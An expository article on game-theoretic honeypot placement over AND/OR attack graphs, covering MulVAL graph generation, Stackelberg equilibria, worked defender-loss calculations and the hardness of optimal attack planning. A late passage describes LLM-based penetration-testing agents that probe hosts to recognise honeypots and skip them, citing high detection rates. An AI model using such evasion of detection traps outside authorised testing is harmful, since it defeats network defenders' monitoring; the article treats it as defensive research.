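# Honeypot placement games on AND/OR attack graphs

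## Attack graphs, honeypots and security games

A honeypot placement game on an attack graph is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker over a computer network. The defender runs the network and adds a limited number of honeypots, which are fake machines or services meant to catch intruders. The attacker learns the defender's strategy for placing them, then chooses the most rewarding plan of attack, which usually has several steps. The attack graph shows which steps an intruder can take on a particular network, what each step requires and what it yields.

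The model draws on two fields. Network security researchers developed attack graphs from the late 1990s to find out how far an intruder could get. Game theorists worked out how to protect places such as airports from attackers who can watch the guards. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues combined the two in *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*. Durkota's doctoral thesis from Prague, *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems* (2018), extended the model to attackers who are unsure which network they face.

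### A break-in that takes several steps

Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, describe a small company network with an internet-facing web server and, behind a second firewall, a file server and an employee's workstation. A known flaw in the web server's software lets an outsider run code on it. The intruder can then reach the file server, because the inner firewall allows traffic from the web server. If the file server's sharing settings are lax, the intruder can overwrite files on it directly. If the settings are tight but the file-sharing software has a flaw, the intruder can take over the file server instead. Either way, the intruder puts a malicious copy in place of a program that the workstation loads from the file server, waits for the employee to run the copy, and then controls the workstation.

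A vulnerability scanner checks each machine against a database of known flaws and lists the ones it finds. On this network, the list has an entry for the web server, perhaps one for the file server, and none for the workstation, which is the machine the intruder ends up controlling. The list also omits the firewall rule, the sharing settings and the fact that the workstation regularly loads programs from elsewhere.

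A list of flaws can also overstate risk. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou (2011) describe a database server that an intruder can reach only through a web server. The database server's flaw scores 8.5 out of 10 for severity and the web server's scores 7.6, so an administrator who works down the list by severity would start with the database. But the web server's flaw is harder to exploit. They put the chance of success at 0.2 for the web server and 0.6 for the database, so the whole break-in succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

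### Trees, states and dependencies

The attack tree, which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, is the oldest of the common notations. Its root is the attacker's goal, which branches into subgoals. The attacker needs only one of the subgoals at an OR branch but all of them at an AND branch. Analysts mostly draw these trees by hand. A strict tree also has to repeat subgoals that several branches share. In the company network, control of the web server has to appear twice, once under each way of getting access to the file server.

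In a state-based attack graph, each node is a complete description of the network at one moment, rather than a subgoal, and each edge is an attack step that moves the network from one state to another. The best-known version is by Oleg Sheyner and colleagues, from 2002, and Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint it in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Formally, the graph consists of a set of states $S$, a transition relation $\tau \subseteq S \times S$, a set of initial states $S_0$ and a set of success states $S_s$. An attack is any path from a state in $S_0$ to a state in $S_s$. Sheyner's group generated the graph with a model checker, a program that searches the states of a system for violations of a given rule, such as "the intruder never gets administrator rights on host 2".

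The problem is that the number of snapshots can grow exponentially. If $n$ facts about a network can each be true or false, there are $2^n$ combinations. For ten machines that an intruder can compromise independently and in any order, the state-based graph has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ nodes and 5,120 edges. Its more than 3.6 million paths from "none compromised" to "all compromised" differ only in the order of the steps. For twenty machines, the graph has over a million nodes.

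In practice an intruder cannot bring about every combination. Sheyner's first example, with two target hosts, had 91 true-or-false variables and therefore $2^{91}$ conceivable states, but only 101 were reachable, and the tool finished in about five seconds. With two more hosts, four more attack types and some more vulnerabilities, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190 and the run took two hours. Most of that time went into building the graph, and the search itself took five minutes. When Ou and colleagues tried the tool on ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each, they got a graph with ten million edges.

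A dependency attack graph avoids this by giving each fact its own node. It has two kinds of node:

- A **fact node** is a statement about the network that is true or false, such as "the attacker can run code on the web server". It is an OR node, since any one successful action that leads to it makes it true.
- An **action node** is a single attack step. It is an AND node, since the attacker can try it only when all its preconditions are true.

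A graph with five nodes can show both AND and OR. Two of the nodes are the facts "the attacker can reach the database server over the network" and "the database software has a flaw". Arrows run from both facts to the action "exploit the flaw", which is the AND because the attacker needs both to try it. A second action, "guess the password", needs only the connection. Arrows from the two actions meet at the fact "the attacker controls the database", which is the OR because success at either action is enough. Patching the flaw removes only the first action, whereas a firewall rule that cuts the connection removes both. If the exploit works with probability 0.6 and the guess with probability 0.2, independently, an attacker who is willing to try both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

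For the ten independent machines, the dependency graph needs ten fact nodes for "compromised" and ten action nodes, plus the facts the actions start from. Twenty machines need twice as many. Graphs of real networks grow somewhat faster, because many facts concern pairs of machines (which host can talk to which), but the growth is still polynomial. Ou and colleagues derived a running time that grows with the square of the number of hosts, provided table look-ups take constant time, and measured growth between the square and the cube on networks of up to 1,000 machines. A year earlier, Lippmann and Ingols had found no system that had analysed more than 20 hosts (*An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, 2005).

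A dependency graph represents the attacker's plans only implicitly, and a small graph can contain exponentially many of them. Building the graph takes little computation, but finding the best plan in it is much harder.

### Monotonicity

The compact graph depends on monotonicity, an assumption that Paul Ammann and colleagues introduced in 2002. It means that once a fact becomes true during an attack, it stays true. The intruder never loses a privilege, and taking one step never prevents a later one.

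Under this assumption, a program can find everything the intruder can eventually reach. It starts from the facts that hold at the outset, finds every action whose preconditions are all true, marks the effects of those actions as true, and repeats until nothing changes. Each fact changes at most once, so with $n$ facts there are at most $n$ useful rounds. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. Without the assumption, order matters, and the program has to track which of the $2^n$ possible combinations of facts holds at each point.

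Lippmann and Ingols note that the assumption excludes actions that make facts false. These include denial-of-service attacks, which knock out a machine or service, and an intruder changing passwords or patching a hole after using it. Ammann's method also fixes in advance which machines can connect to each other, so it misses an intruder who takes over a firewall and rewrites its rules. Ignoring the chance that an exploit will crash its target server makes the attacker look stronger than it is, which is a safe error for a defender, but ignoring rewritten firewall rules makes the attacker look weaker.

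Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis*, which offers a more expressive alternative, argues that monotonic models cannot represent real-world situations. Ou and colleagues answer that nearly all attacks, monotonic or not, result from how the network is configured, and that a model can treat most non-monotonic attacks as monotonic if it omits low-level detail. That is a good answer if we want to know whether an intruder can get in, but it is weaker for predicting which plan an intruder would prefer, since a step that may wreck later steps is worth less than the graph implies. Honeypot placement avoids one large difficulty because the defender makes all its changes before the attack begins, so nobody repairs machines or withdraws privileges halfway through.

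### How MulVAL builds a graph

Most work on honeypot games uses graphs from the free tool MulVAL. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) presented its first version in *MulVAL*. Its inputs are scanner reports on each machine, host and firewall configurations, a public database of known vulnerabilities, a list of users and their accounts, and a policy on who may access what. MulVAL turns these into short logical statements in Datalog, a simple programming language for facts and rules.

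The program then applies a set of general rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new. Under one rule, if a host runs a network service with a flaw that outsiders can exploit to gain privileges, and the attacker can reach the service's port, then the attacker can run code on the host. Under another, an attacker who can run code on one host can reach whatever that host can reach. The 2006 version also records each use of a rule, and this record is the attack graph. Each use becomes an action node, with arrows coming in from the conditions and an arrow going out to the conclusion.

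The first version had 24 rules. They describe techniques rather than individual flaws, so a newly discovered vulnerability requires new facts but seldom a new rule. There was no rule for flaws that leak or corrupt data, because the vulnerability database did not record precisely what leaked.

Connectivity data is a weak point of the input. Zhang and Ou (2016) write in *Documentation for the MulVAL system* that the conversion from scanner reports treats all machines in the same report as able to reach each other freely, unless the user specifies otherwise. This can add routes that don't exist. According to Lippmann and Ingols, tools that infer connectivity from scans alone tend to miss real routes, because one scan from one address exercises only a few of a firewall's rules. There is separate evidence on whether the finished graphs match real networks.

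A plain MulVAL graph shows what is possible but not how likely it is. For a game, each action also needs a probability of success and a cost. Durkota describes two ways to set the probabilities. The first assigns each type of action one of four values: 1.0 (certain), 0.8 (likely), 0.5 (possible) or 0.2 (unlikely). The second derives them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry standard for rating flaws. Singhal and Ou assign 0.9 to flaws with low exploitation complexity, 0.6 to those with medium complexity and 0.2 to those with high complexity. For steps that depend on people, someone has to guess the probability. In one of Singhal and Ou's examples, the user of the tool enters 0.8 for the chance that a careless secretary visits a malicious website.

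These presets are coarse. Durkota found that the results often clustered around two values, one high and one low, and he drew the probabilities for his experiments from a normal distribution instead. MulVAL supplies no action costs. Durkota suggests that a cost could represent the time an exploit takes, the traffic it generates and hence the risk of detection, or the price of the exploit code, but he leaves estimating these costs to future work. Researchers in this literature therefore use a tool to generate the structure of the graphs from a network description, but supply many of the numbers themselves.

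### Fixes and sensors without a reacting attacker

Long before researchers built games on attack graphs, they used them to answer defenders' practical questions, such as which attack steps to block. A set of steps is critical if the intruder cannot reach the goal without using at least one of them, so it must include at least one step from every successful attack. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) proved that finding the smallest critical set is equivalent to minimum hitting set, a classic problem in computer science. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but the paper gives a greedy method with a limit on how much larger its set can be than the smallest one.

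Another question is where to put sensors. In Sheyner's two-host network, an intrusion detection system watched the traffic from outside but not the traffic between the two hosts. Given assumed detection rates for each step, an intruder following the best plan had a 0.2 probability of reaching the goal undetected. A sensor on the link between the hosts reduced this to 0.025, while one on the target host reduced it only to 0.16. Longstaff and Wing reprint these figures.

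The sensor calculation already resembles a game, because it works out the intruder's best plan afresh for each arrangement. But its intruder loses nothing by trying and has no reason to give up or settle for a lesser target, and the analyst compares two arrangements by hand instead of searching for the best one. Sets of fixes that block every route have a related drawback. They stop any attacker, but Durkota points out that this can cost more than making an attack not worth the effort.

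### Honeypots

A honeypot is a fake host or service with no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it deserves attention. Exceptions include scans by the administrator's own vulnerability scanner. On a busy real server, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one session in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector catches every hostile session but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the innocent ones. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

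A honeypot can also waste an intruder's time and let the defender watch how the intruder works, but it is useless if the intruder recognizes it. Durkota and colleagues stress that believable honeypots are costly to set up and maintain. In their model, the defender builds a honeypot by copying a real host's configuration and adding obfuscated data, and the cost depends on the type of host. Some cheaper devices only imitate an operating system.

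Since the budget is limited, the defender has to choose which machines to imitate, and how well the choice works depends partly on the attacker. Fake database servers are of little use if they drive the attacker to a route through the workstations. The defender therefore needs to know how the attacker will respond to each arrangement, which is a problem studied in game theory.

### Games in which one side commits first

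In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. Security researchers treat the defender as the leader, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the keys is public. An attacker might learn the defender's strategy by buying the same planning software or by watching for a while.

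A pure strategy is a single choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices, such as placing a honeypot on the web server with probability 1/3 and on the database with probability 2/3. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other player's strategy. Durkota illustrates these ideas with a small abstract game. In each cell, the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

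| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Up** | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader a higher payoff than Down whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down and announces it first, the follower prefers Right (1 instead of 0), and the leader gets 2. The leader gains by committing to the dominated move because doing so changes the follower's response.

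The leader does better still by mixing. If the leader plays Up with probability $p$, the follower expects $2p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, and so prefers Right when $p$ is below 1/3. When the follower plays Right, the leader expects $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which rises with $p$. The leader therefore wants the largest $p$ at which the follower is still willing to play Right, which is 1/3. At that point the follower is indifferent, expecting 2/3 from either reply.

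The leader's payoff now depends on how the follower breaks the tie. The leader gets 7/3 if the follower picks Right and 1/3 if it picks Left. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment on the assumption that an indifferent follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This optimistic assumption is harmless in the example because the leader can play Up with a probability just under 1/3, which makes Right strictly better for the follower and still gives the leader almost 7/3. This argument requires a mixed strategy, though. A defender who must commit to a single placement of honeypots cannot adjust the probabilities slightly, so in that case the tie-breaking rule is only a convention.

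The game in the table is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not always the other's loss. In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the leader has no advantage, because by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, announcing the best mixture first gives the same expected payoff as playing at the same time. Contests over networks are rarely zero-sum. An attacker who spends a week on an exploit that fails loses that time without the defender gaining it, and the money a defender spends on honeypots does not go to the attacker.

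## How the honeypot game on an AND/OR graph works

In the game Durkota and colleagues presented in 2015, the attacker knows how many honeypots of each kind there are but not which machines are honeypots. After the attacker chooses a plan, chance determines whether each step succeeds, fails or runs into a honeypot.

### Host types and the defender's budget

Many machines on a network look the same to an intruder, so the model groups machines with the same services and connections into one host type. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, also require that they have the same vulnerabilities and the same value to the players. Twenty identical workstations then appear in the attack graph as a single type, so the graph grows with the number of types rather than the number of machines.

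Let $T$ be the set of host types and $y_t$ the number of real hosts of type $t$. The defender chooses $x_t$, the number of honeypots of each type, within a budget of $k$:

$$\sum_{t \in T} x_t \le k$$

Afterwards the network has $z_t = x_t + y_t$ hosts of type $t$. The defender can leave part of the budget unspent. With three host types and a budget of one, there are four possible placements: no honeypot, or one honeypot of any of the three types. With $|T|$ host types and a budget of $k$ honeypots, there are $\binom{|T|+k}{k}$ placements, which comes to 1,716 for seven types and a budget of six. The program from 2015 checks every placement and saves time by reusing the results of recurring subproblems.

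Each honeypot of type $t$ costs the defender $c(t)$. The model allows any costs, but in their experiments Durkota and colleagues set each one to a fixed share of the host type's value, because valuable hosts are generally harder to imitate.

### What an attack step costs and yields

Three things describe each action $a$ in the attack graph:

- $p_a$, the probability that the action succeeds once its preconditions are true
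- $c_a$, the cost to the attacker, who pays it whether or not the action succeeds
- $\tau_a$, the set of host types that the action touches

The attacker receives a reward $r_f$ when fact $f$ becomes true, for example when it gains control of a particular server, but receives no reward for the actions themselves. It can also stop at any time and keep the rewards it has collected. Without this option, the model could not represent an attacker who decides that the next step isn't worth the effort.

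A small example in the 2015 paper shows why the order of steps matters. A database is worth 1,000 to the attacker, and access to the internal network is worth 100 in itself. Once inside, the attacker can try a remote exploit, which works with probability 0.45 and costs 5. It can also attack the database's password, which works with probability 0.21 and costs 9, but this also requires a dictionary of likely passwords. Compiling the dictionary always works, costs 11 and touches no host, so $\tau_a$ is empty and the attacker can't meet a honeypot. The best plan is to compile the dictionary only after the remote exploit has failed, rather than at the outset, because the attacker often won't need it.

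### The chance of touching a honeypot

When the attacker touches a host type for the first time, it draws one host of that type at random, with equal probabilities. If the host is a honeypot, the defender detects the attacker immediately and the attack ends. The chance of drawing a real host is $y_t / z_t$. An action that touches several new types at once is safe only if the attacker draws a real host of every type. If $\tau$ is the set of types that the attacker has already touched, the chance of touching a honeypot is therefore

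$$h = 1 - \prod_{t \in \tau_a \setminus \tau} \frac{y_t}{z_t}$$

For example, one fake PC among ten real ones gives $h = 1/11$, and one fake database beside one real database gives $h = 1/2$. An action that touches both types for the first time has $h = 1 - \frac{10}{11} \times \frac{1}{2} = 6/11$. If the attacker has already touched every type that an action involves, the product is empty and $h$ is zero.

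An action can have three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker touches a honeypot | $h$ | The attack ends |
| No honeypot, and the action succeeds | $p_a(1-h)$ | The action's effects become true, and the attacker collects any new rewards |
| No honeypot, and the action fails | $(1-p_a)(1-h)$ | The attack continues without those effects |

The attacker spends $c_a$ in all three cases and keeps what it gained before touching a honeypot. In one branch of a game tree in the paper on approximate solutions, the attacker spends 4 to capture a host worth 10, then spends 8 on a second action and touches a honeypot. Its final payoff is 10 − 4 − 8 = −2. The basic model has no penalty for getting caught, so a honeypot hurts the attacker only by stopping the attack before it can bring further rewards.

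After the first contact with a host type, the attacker's later actions against that type all go to the host it drew. They carry no further risk of touching a honeypot, since a honeypot would already have ended the attack. Durkota and colleagues argue that a rational attacker would not switch to another host of the same type, because rewards depend on the type, so capturing a second web server brings nothing new, and each new host could be a honeypot.

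The first reason is sound after an attack succeeds, but after one fails it also requires assuming that whatever stopped the attack on one machine would stop it on the copies. This is plausible for a software flaw, since the copies have the same configuration. It is less plausible for steps that depend on people, because if one employee ignores a malicious link, the next may still click on it.

### Attack policies and their value

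Any step may fail, so a good plan has to cover what the attacker does next after either outcome. An attack policy does this with a tree in which every node is an action with two branches, one for success and one for failure. Every policy is finite because the attacker never tries the same action twice. Standard planning programs often produce a fixed sequence of steps, which gives no guidance once a step has failed.

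Let $U(v)$ be the expected value of following a policy from node $v$ onwards, where $a$ is the action at that node. The nodes after success and failure are $v^+$ and $v^-$, and $r_a$ is the total reward for the facts that the action would make true for the first time. Then

$$U(v) = (1-h)\big[\,p_a\,(r_a + U(v^+)) + (1-p_a)\,U(v^-)\,\big] - c_a$$

Stopping has a value of zero. Durkota first gives this recursion without honeypots ($h = 0$), then adds the chance that the attack ends at a first contact.

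To find the best policy, a program works backwards from the last possible steps. At each point it tracks the actions that remain, the facts that are true and the host types the attacker has touched. The touched types matter because they determine $h$. The program then picks the action with the highest value, or stops if no action is worth its cost. This problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices with uncertain results. The search is very hard on large graphs, but small ones can be solved by hand.

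### The two payoffs

The attacker maximises its expected rewards minus the expected cost of its actions. The defender minimises a loss with two parts, which are the expected value of what the attacker captures, $L$, and the price of the honeypots:

$$\ell(x, \xi) = L(x, \xi) + \sum_{t \in T} c(t)\,x_t$$

Here $\xi$ is the attacker's policy. If $\xi^*(x)$ is the best policy against placement $x$, the defender's best placement is

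$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\ \ell\big(x,\ \xi^*(x)\big)$$

As in any strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

In the experiments, both players put the same value on each host, although the model doesn't require this. The game is still not zero-sum because each player also has private costs. The defender gains nothing from raising the attacker's costs unless this leads the attacker to change or abandon its plan.

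The defender also commits to one placement here instead of randomising over several. Randomising would not help, because the attacker learns the actual number of honeypots of each type before it attacks. The defender's expected loss would therefore be the average of the losses from the individual placements, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Randomising becomes useful once the attacker is unsure which network it faces.

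### A database behind a web server and ten PCs

Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016), in *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games*, illustrate the model with a small network that also appears in the thesis. It has one web server, ten identical PCs and one database server. Control of the database is worth 1,000, and no other host has any value of its own. (A figure in the thesis misprints the reward as 10,000, but the text and the calculations use 1,000.)

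The attacker starts on the internet. It must first gain network access to the database, which it can do in three ways. It can then take over the database in two ways.

| Action | Host type | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on a PC through a malicious website | PC | 0.8 | 2 |
| Exploit a flaw in the web server | Web server | 0.2 | 5 |
| Exploit a flaw in a PC's browser | PC | 0.3 | 8 |
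| Exploit a flaw in the database server | Database | 0.4 | 5 |
| Guess the database password by brute force | Database | 0.1 | 9 |

In the attack graph, network access is an OR node with arrows from the first three actions, and each action is an AND node.

We can find the attacker's best policy by working backward from the last action. Suppose the attacker has network access and the database exploit has already failed. Only password guessing is left, which is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 9 = 91. One step earlier, trying the exploit and then guessing if it fails is worth 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 91 − 5 = 449.6. Guessing first is worth 446.5, so the attacker starts with the exploit.

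Network access is therefore worth 449.6 to the attacker. The values of the three ways in follow from this, again starting with the last resort:

- With only the browser exploit left, the attack is worth 0.3 × 449.6 − 8 = 126.9.
- With the web server exploit first and the browser exploit in reserve, it is worth 0.2 × 449.6 + 0.8 × 126.9 − 5 = 186.4.
- With the malicious website first and the other two in reserve, it is worth 0.8 × 449.6 + 0.2 × 186.4 − 2 = 395.0.

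These are the values in the thesis's policy. The attacker begins with the malicious website, turns to the web server if that fails, and tries the browser exploit last.

All three ways in fail with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112, so the attacker gets network access with probability 0.888. Both database actions fail with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.46. The defender's expected loss is 0.888 × 0.46 × 1,000, or about 408. The attacker's expected payoff is about 13.5 lower because it also subtracts the average total cost of the steps the attacker takes.

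### Adding one honeypot

Now suppose the defender can place at most one honeypot. The figures below are a worked example of the game on this network, and they ignore the honeypot's price for now.

| Honeypot | Chance of touching it at first contact | Order of the ways in | Attacker's payoff | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Website, web server, browser | 395.0 | 408 |
| Database | 1/2 | Website, web server, browser | 193.1 | 204 |
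| PC | 1/11 | Web server, website, browser | 363.4 | 380 |
| Web server | 1/2 | Website, browser, web server | 388.7 | 402 |

The fake database works best by far. Every successful attack has to touch the database, and half of the attacks that reach it now end at first contact. An attacker who gets past this contact knows that the host is real, so password guessing adds no further risk of hitting a honeypot. The value of network access falls from 449.6 to 0.5 × (0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 91) − 5 = 222.3. All the steps remain worthwhile in the same order, and the defender's loss falls by half.

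A fake PC lowers the value of the attack much less than a fake database does, partly because it is only one of eleven PCs. The defender would need ten fake PCs to produce the same 1/2 chance of contact as one fake database. The attacker also adapts by trying the web server first. That exploit works only one time in five, but it is now the best opening move because the attacker has to risk touching a PC only if it fails. Turning to the PCs at that point is worth 348.1, so the whole attack is worth 0.2 × 449.6 + 0.8 × 348.1 − 5 = 363.4. Starting with the malicious website would be worth (10/11) × (0.8 × 449.6 + 0.2 × 186.4) − 2 = 358.9.

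The change of order also makes the honeypots less useful to the defender. If the attacker kept to its old plan, the fake PC would reduce the loss by 37, to 371. Because the attacker changes its plan, the loss falls by only 29, to 380. With the fake web server, the attacker moves the web server to the end of its list and seldom reaches it. A defender who expected the old order would predict that the loss would fall by about 20, but it actually falls by about 6.

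The database is a choke point, a host type that most or all attack routes must pass through. It is also the only valuable host, so this example cannot show whether it is better to protect choke points or valuable hosts when the two differ.

### Prices, deterrence and the option to stop

The ranking may change once honeypots cost money. In the first case study of the 2016 article, based on a television company's network, the main target is also worth 1,000. A honeypot that imitates it costs 130, and a fake PC costs 30. At these prices, one fake database would bring the defender's total loss in our example to 204 + 130 = 334, well below the 408 with no honeypot. The fake PC would bring it to about 410, slightly worse than no honeypot.

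A second fake database isn't worth buying either, so the defender would stop at one honeypot even with a large budget. With two fakes and one real database, the attacker draws the real one with probability 1/3, and the loss from attacks falls to 136. The second honeypot therefore saves 68 but costs 130.

None of these placements deters the attacker, because the steps cost so little compared with the prize that even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. Under the basic rules, the defender would need 60 fake databases beside the real one to make the attacker prefer not to attack.

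A penalty for getting caught changes this considerably. In the television case study, the attacker loses 200 if the defender detects it. With that penalty and two fake databases, the attacker in our example tries only the malicious website and gives up if that fails. With three, it doesn't attack at all. But three fakes cost 390 at the price above, while the defender's total loss with one fake is only 334, so the best defence in this case is to tolerate some attacks.

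The number of honeypots needed to deter an attack depends heavily on the penalty, which is hard to estimate. An intruder in another country may lose little more than an IP address, while an employee may lose a job.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in this game knows how many honeypots of each type the defender has added. Durkota and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and justify it as the worst case, in which the attacker is very well informed. The assumption also simplifies the calculation, since the attacker faces one known network with known odds. The paper on approximate solutions instead assumes that the attacker knows the total number of honeypots but not their types.

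Extra knowledge can never reduce the attacker's best payoff, but it can also help the defender. In the example with the fake PC, secrecy helps the defender because an attacker who doesn't know about the honeypot keeps to its old plan and causes a loss of 371, compared with 380 for an informed attacker. With three fake databases and a penalty of 200, secrecy hurts the defender. An informed attacker stays away and the defender loses nothing to attacks, while an uninformed attacker goes ahead and succeeds often enough to cause an expected loss of 102. The model's results are therefore not an upper limit on the damage that a less informed attacker could do.

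The defender also needs a lot of information. To predict the attacker's best policy, it must know their success probabilities, costs and rewards, and assume that they calculate correctly. In the workshop version of the 2015 paper (*ACySE2015 proceedings*, 2015), Durkota and colleagues suggest extending the model to attackers with limited rationality and to several types of attacker with different aims.

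### What happens after contact

The rule that one contact ends the attack assumes that the defender notices immediately and can shut the intruder out. Durkota describes two other responses in the thesis. The defender might let the intruder continue to learn what they want, or might trace the connection back to find out how the intruder got in. Tracing is useful when the honeypot sits deep inside the network, because the intruder must have compromised something else to reach it.

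Blocking also has a weakness, because an attacker who is shut out still remembers the route and now knows which type of machine includes a honeypot. The attacker could return to the point just before the failed step and try again, hoping to reach a real host. Durkota suggests modelling this by allowing repeated attempts, with a penalty each time the attacker touches a honeypot. The penalty might be proportional to the cost of the steps that the attacker has to repeat from a different address. Another option is to limit the number of attempts.

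In our example with one fake database, letting the attacker return once and draw again at random raises its chance of reaching the real database from 1/2 to 3/4, and the defender's loss from 204 to 306. A second draw is worth 222.3 to the attacker, so a penalty below that amount would not deter it. If the attacker remembers which of the two machines was the fake, one return visit completely cancels the honeypot's protection.

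*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule closer to this one. Its attacker is a program built on a large language model (LLM), with a fixed budget for running the model. If the attacker breaks into a machine and then finds signs of a honeypot, it leaves and moves on to the next target. The mistake uses up some of the budget, but the attack can continue. This rule suits an attacker with many separate targets on the internet better than one inside a company network, where a single alarm may lead the defender to search every machine.

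### Whether the fakes are convincing

The formula for $h$ assumes that the attacker chooses blindly among hosts of the same type. The 2016 article makes this assumption explicit by stating that a honeypot looks exactly like the host it copies. Durkota and colleagues leave the attacker's attempts to detect honeypots to future work.

Real honeypots often fall short of this. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on honeypots and language models, attackers can identify common open-source honeypots from the way they handle network protocols, and some from delays in their replies. Xie and colleagues' attacker runs such a test before it tries to break in. It sends each host unusual messages, compares the replies with those of known honeypots and real systems, and skips hosts that look fake. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that AI attackers identified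 19 percent of honeypots without help and 97 percent when told about known signs.

Now suppose the attacker recognizes the fake database with probability $q$ before committing to a target, and otherwise picks a target at random. The chance of touching the honeypot falls from 1/2 to $(1-q)/2$. At $q = 0.5$ the defender's loss is 306, the same as with one blind return visit. At $q = 0.97$ the loss is 402, so the honeypot saves only about 6, compared with 204 when the attacker never recognizes it.

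This calculation favours the attacker by assuming that recognising a honeypot carries no risk. The attacker usually has to send a host some messages to tell whether it is a honeypot, and in the game any contact with a honeypot ends the attack. Recognition therefore helps only if the defender ignores light probing or responds too slowly. The defender can reasonably react to the first message on an internal network, where a honeypot should receive hardly any traffic, but constant scanning makes this impractical on the open internet.

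A defender can also copy a real machine's configuration, as the model assumes, instead of using an off-the-shelf imitation. The copy behaves like the original, though it may still lack normal users and recent files. It probably also costs more, which counts against it in the defender's calculation.

### Whether the steps are independent

In the model, the result of one action does not change the cost or success probability of any other. Durkota acknowledges that real actions may be correlated. For example, a network scan might change the attacker's estimate of whether an exploit will work. But $N$ actions have $N(N-1)$ direct relationships to specify. The television company's graph has 61 actions, which gives 3,660 relationships, far too many to estimate by hand.

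Other work on attack graphs makes similar choices. *FASHION* (2019) explains that researchers often assume independence because correlated probabilities make the problem much harder. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) assumes that success against one host does not affect the chance of exploiting the same flaw on another. It also assumes that all attackers have the same skills and don't improve during an attack.

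The assumption can make the estimated loss too high or too low. In the database network without honeypots, the malicious website and the browser exploit both target the same PC. If good protection on that PC stops both, the browser exploit is useless once the website has failed. The attacker's chance of getting network access then drops from 0.888 to 0.84, and the defender's loss from 408 to 386. But the ten PCs have different users, and if each user falls for the malicious website independently with probability 0.8, an attacker who tries them one after another is almost certain to get in. The loss then rises to about 460.

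The second case also affects where a honeypot helps. An attacker who works through many PCs is much more likely to touch a fake one than an attacker who draws one PC and stays on it. The model keeps the attacker on its first host, so it may understate both the danger from large groups of similar machines and the value of hiding honeypots among them.

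## What is proved about the attacker's best plan

The honeypot game assumes that the attacker always finds the best attack policy, but large graphs have far too many policies to compare one by one. Finding the best policy is provably hard in general, though known rules let a program skip many of the comparisons. One of the most useful rules can fail when the network contains honeypots.

### Why planning is hard

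Planning can be hard even when every step is certain to work and there are no honeypots. Suppose a vault opens only to someone who holds twenty different passwords, and each server on the network stores a few of them. Breaking into a server costs 1, and the vault is worth far more than the total cost of breaking into every server. The attacker then wants the smallest group of servers that together store all twenty passwords. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. It is hard because servers may store some of the same passwords, so the value of breaking into one depends on which others the attacker has chosen.

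A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling, routing and logic problems. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

Durkota and colleagues state that finding the best attack plan is NP-hard, citing *Finding optimal satisficing strategies for and-or trees* (Greiner, Hayward and colleagues, 2006). That paper studies how to determine, at the lowest expected cost, whether a logical expression is true. Learning the value of each variable requires a test with a known cost and probability of success. An attack on a single, very valuable target has the same form. The attack steps are the tests, and the expression describes which combinations of steps reach the target. If the target is valuable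 enough, the attacker never gives up while a route remains, so the best plan is the one with the lowest expected cost of finding out whether any route works.

The 2006 paper describes the task as typically NP-hard, for example when the same test can occur many times in the expression or when test results are correlated. The hardness result does not cover the paper's next topic, AND/OR trees in which the tests are independent and each occurs only once. Jankowska (2004), in *Probabilistic And-Or Tree Resolution*, describes the complexity of the tree problem as unknown.

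*Optimal Depth-First Strategies for And-Or Trees* (Greiner, Hayward and Molloy, 2002) cites a 1974 result that finding the best plan is NP-hard if a test can have more than one path to the goal, even when every test is certain to succeed. Attack graphs usually meet this condition because one fact can serve several later actions. In the database network, for instance, both actions against the database need network access.

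Preconditions can also make planning hard. The review *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the lowest-cost order is NP-complete when the goal requires every test in a set and some tests can only follow others.

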